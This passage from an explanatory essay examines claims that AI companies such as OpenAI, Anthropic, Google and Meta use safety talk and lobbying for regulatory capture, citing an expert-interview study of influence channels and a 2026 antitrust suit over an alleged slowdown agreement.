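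The narrower theory also doesn't explain OpenAI's timing well. Open-weight competition became much more threatening in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong free model. If OpenAI had wanted a licence in order to suppress such models, that was the time to press for one. Instead, Altman dropped the idea in April, and OpenAI released its own open-weight models in August. The theory better fits a request in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which suggested that allied countries ban Chinese-made models that put users' privacy and security at risk. There are real security arguments for such a ban, but it would also have removed a cheap competitor.

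*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Their election spending in California is consistent with that. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten state legislative races there, Politico reported. The two companies had mostly tried to soften the state's AI bills.

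Anthropic is the exception, because it has spent heavily on the side of stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went on elections, according to Sledge. By October 2025 the capture accusation had largely moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic has at least kept supporting regulation through several real bills and a change of government that made that position unpopular. Such persistence is hard to explain as empty talk, though a company seeking an advantage could show it too.

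### How companies influence AI policy

The 17 experts whom Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* most often mentioned these channels of influence:

| Channel | Experts who raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which problems lawmakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | They lobby and argue for particular policies |
| Academic capture | 10 | They influence researchers, for example through funding |
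| Information management | 9 | They control what officials and the public learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious people in the industry |
| Media capture | 7 | They influence how journalists cover AI |

The lobbying totals measure only part of the second channel, and the Senate hearing of May 2023 involved at least two others. Senators spent much of the hearing discussing models that did not yet exist, as Sarah Myers West complained, and one senator asked whether Altman might run the new agency.

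The study has a small sample of 17 people, and it counts how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often that channel changed a law. Experts on AI policy may also be more likely to notice influence they meet in their own work, such as research funding, than a private call to a governor's office. The study was published in 2024, before Leading the Future existed.

Newer research looks at particular channels of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments, which leave a written record, bring evidence to regulators. It cites Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which argues that companies use "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 accusation that safety was an excuse for more regulation.

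### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

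The suspicion resembles the one from 2023, that talk of danger is a cover for limiting competition. The supposed victims are now customers, who would wait longer for better products during a slowdown, rather than the companies trying to enter the market that a licence would have hurt. A slowdown could also save the leading companies money they would otherwise spend competing with one another.

American companies may generally lobby together for a law that harms their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the same rivalry that Stigler studied. Altman's request for licensing was therefore lawful whatever his motive. A private agreement between competitors to hold back products has no such protection. OpenAI's founders came close to proposing one in May 2023 when they suggested an agreed limit on the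 growth of AI capabilities, though they did so publicly.

Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement, because the executives may share a worry or want to please the same audience. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still releasing stronger models that November. To win, the subscribers would probably need evidence of private messages or meetings in which the companies promised one another to slow down.
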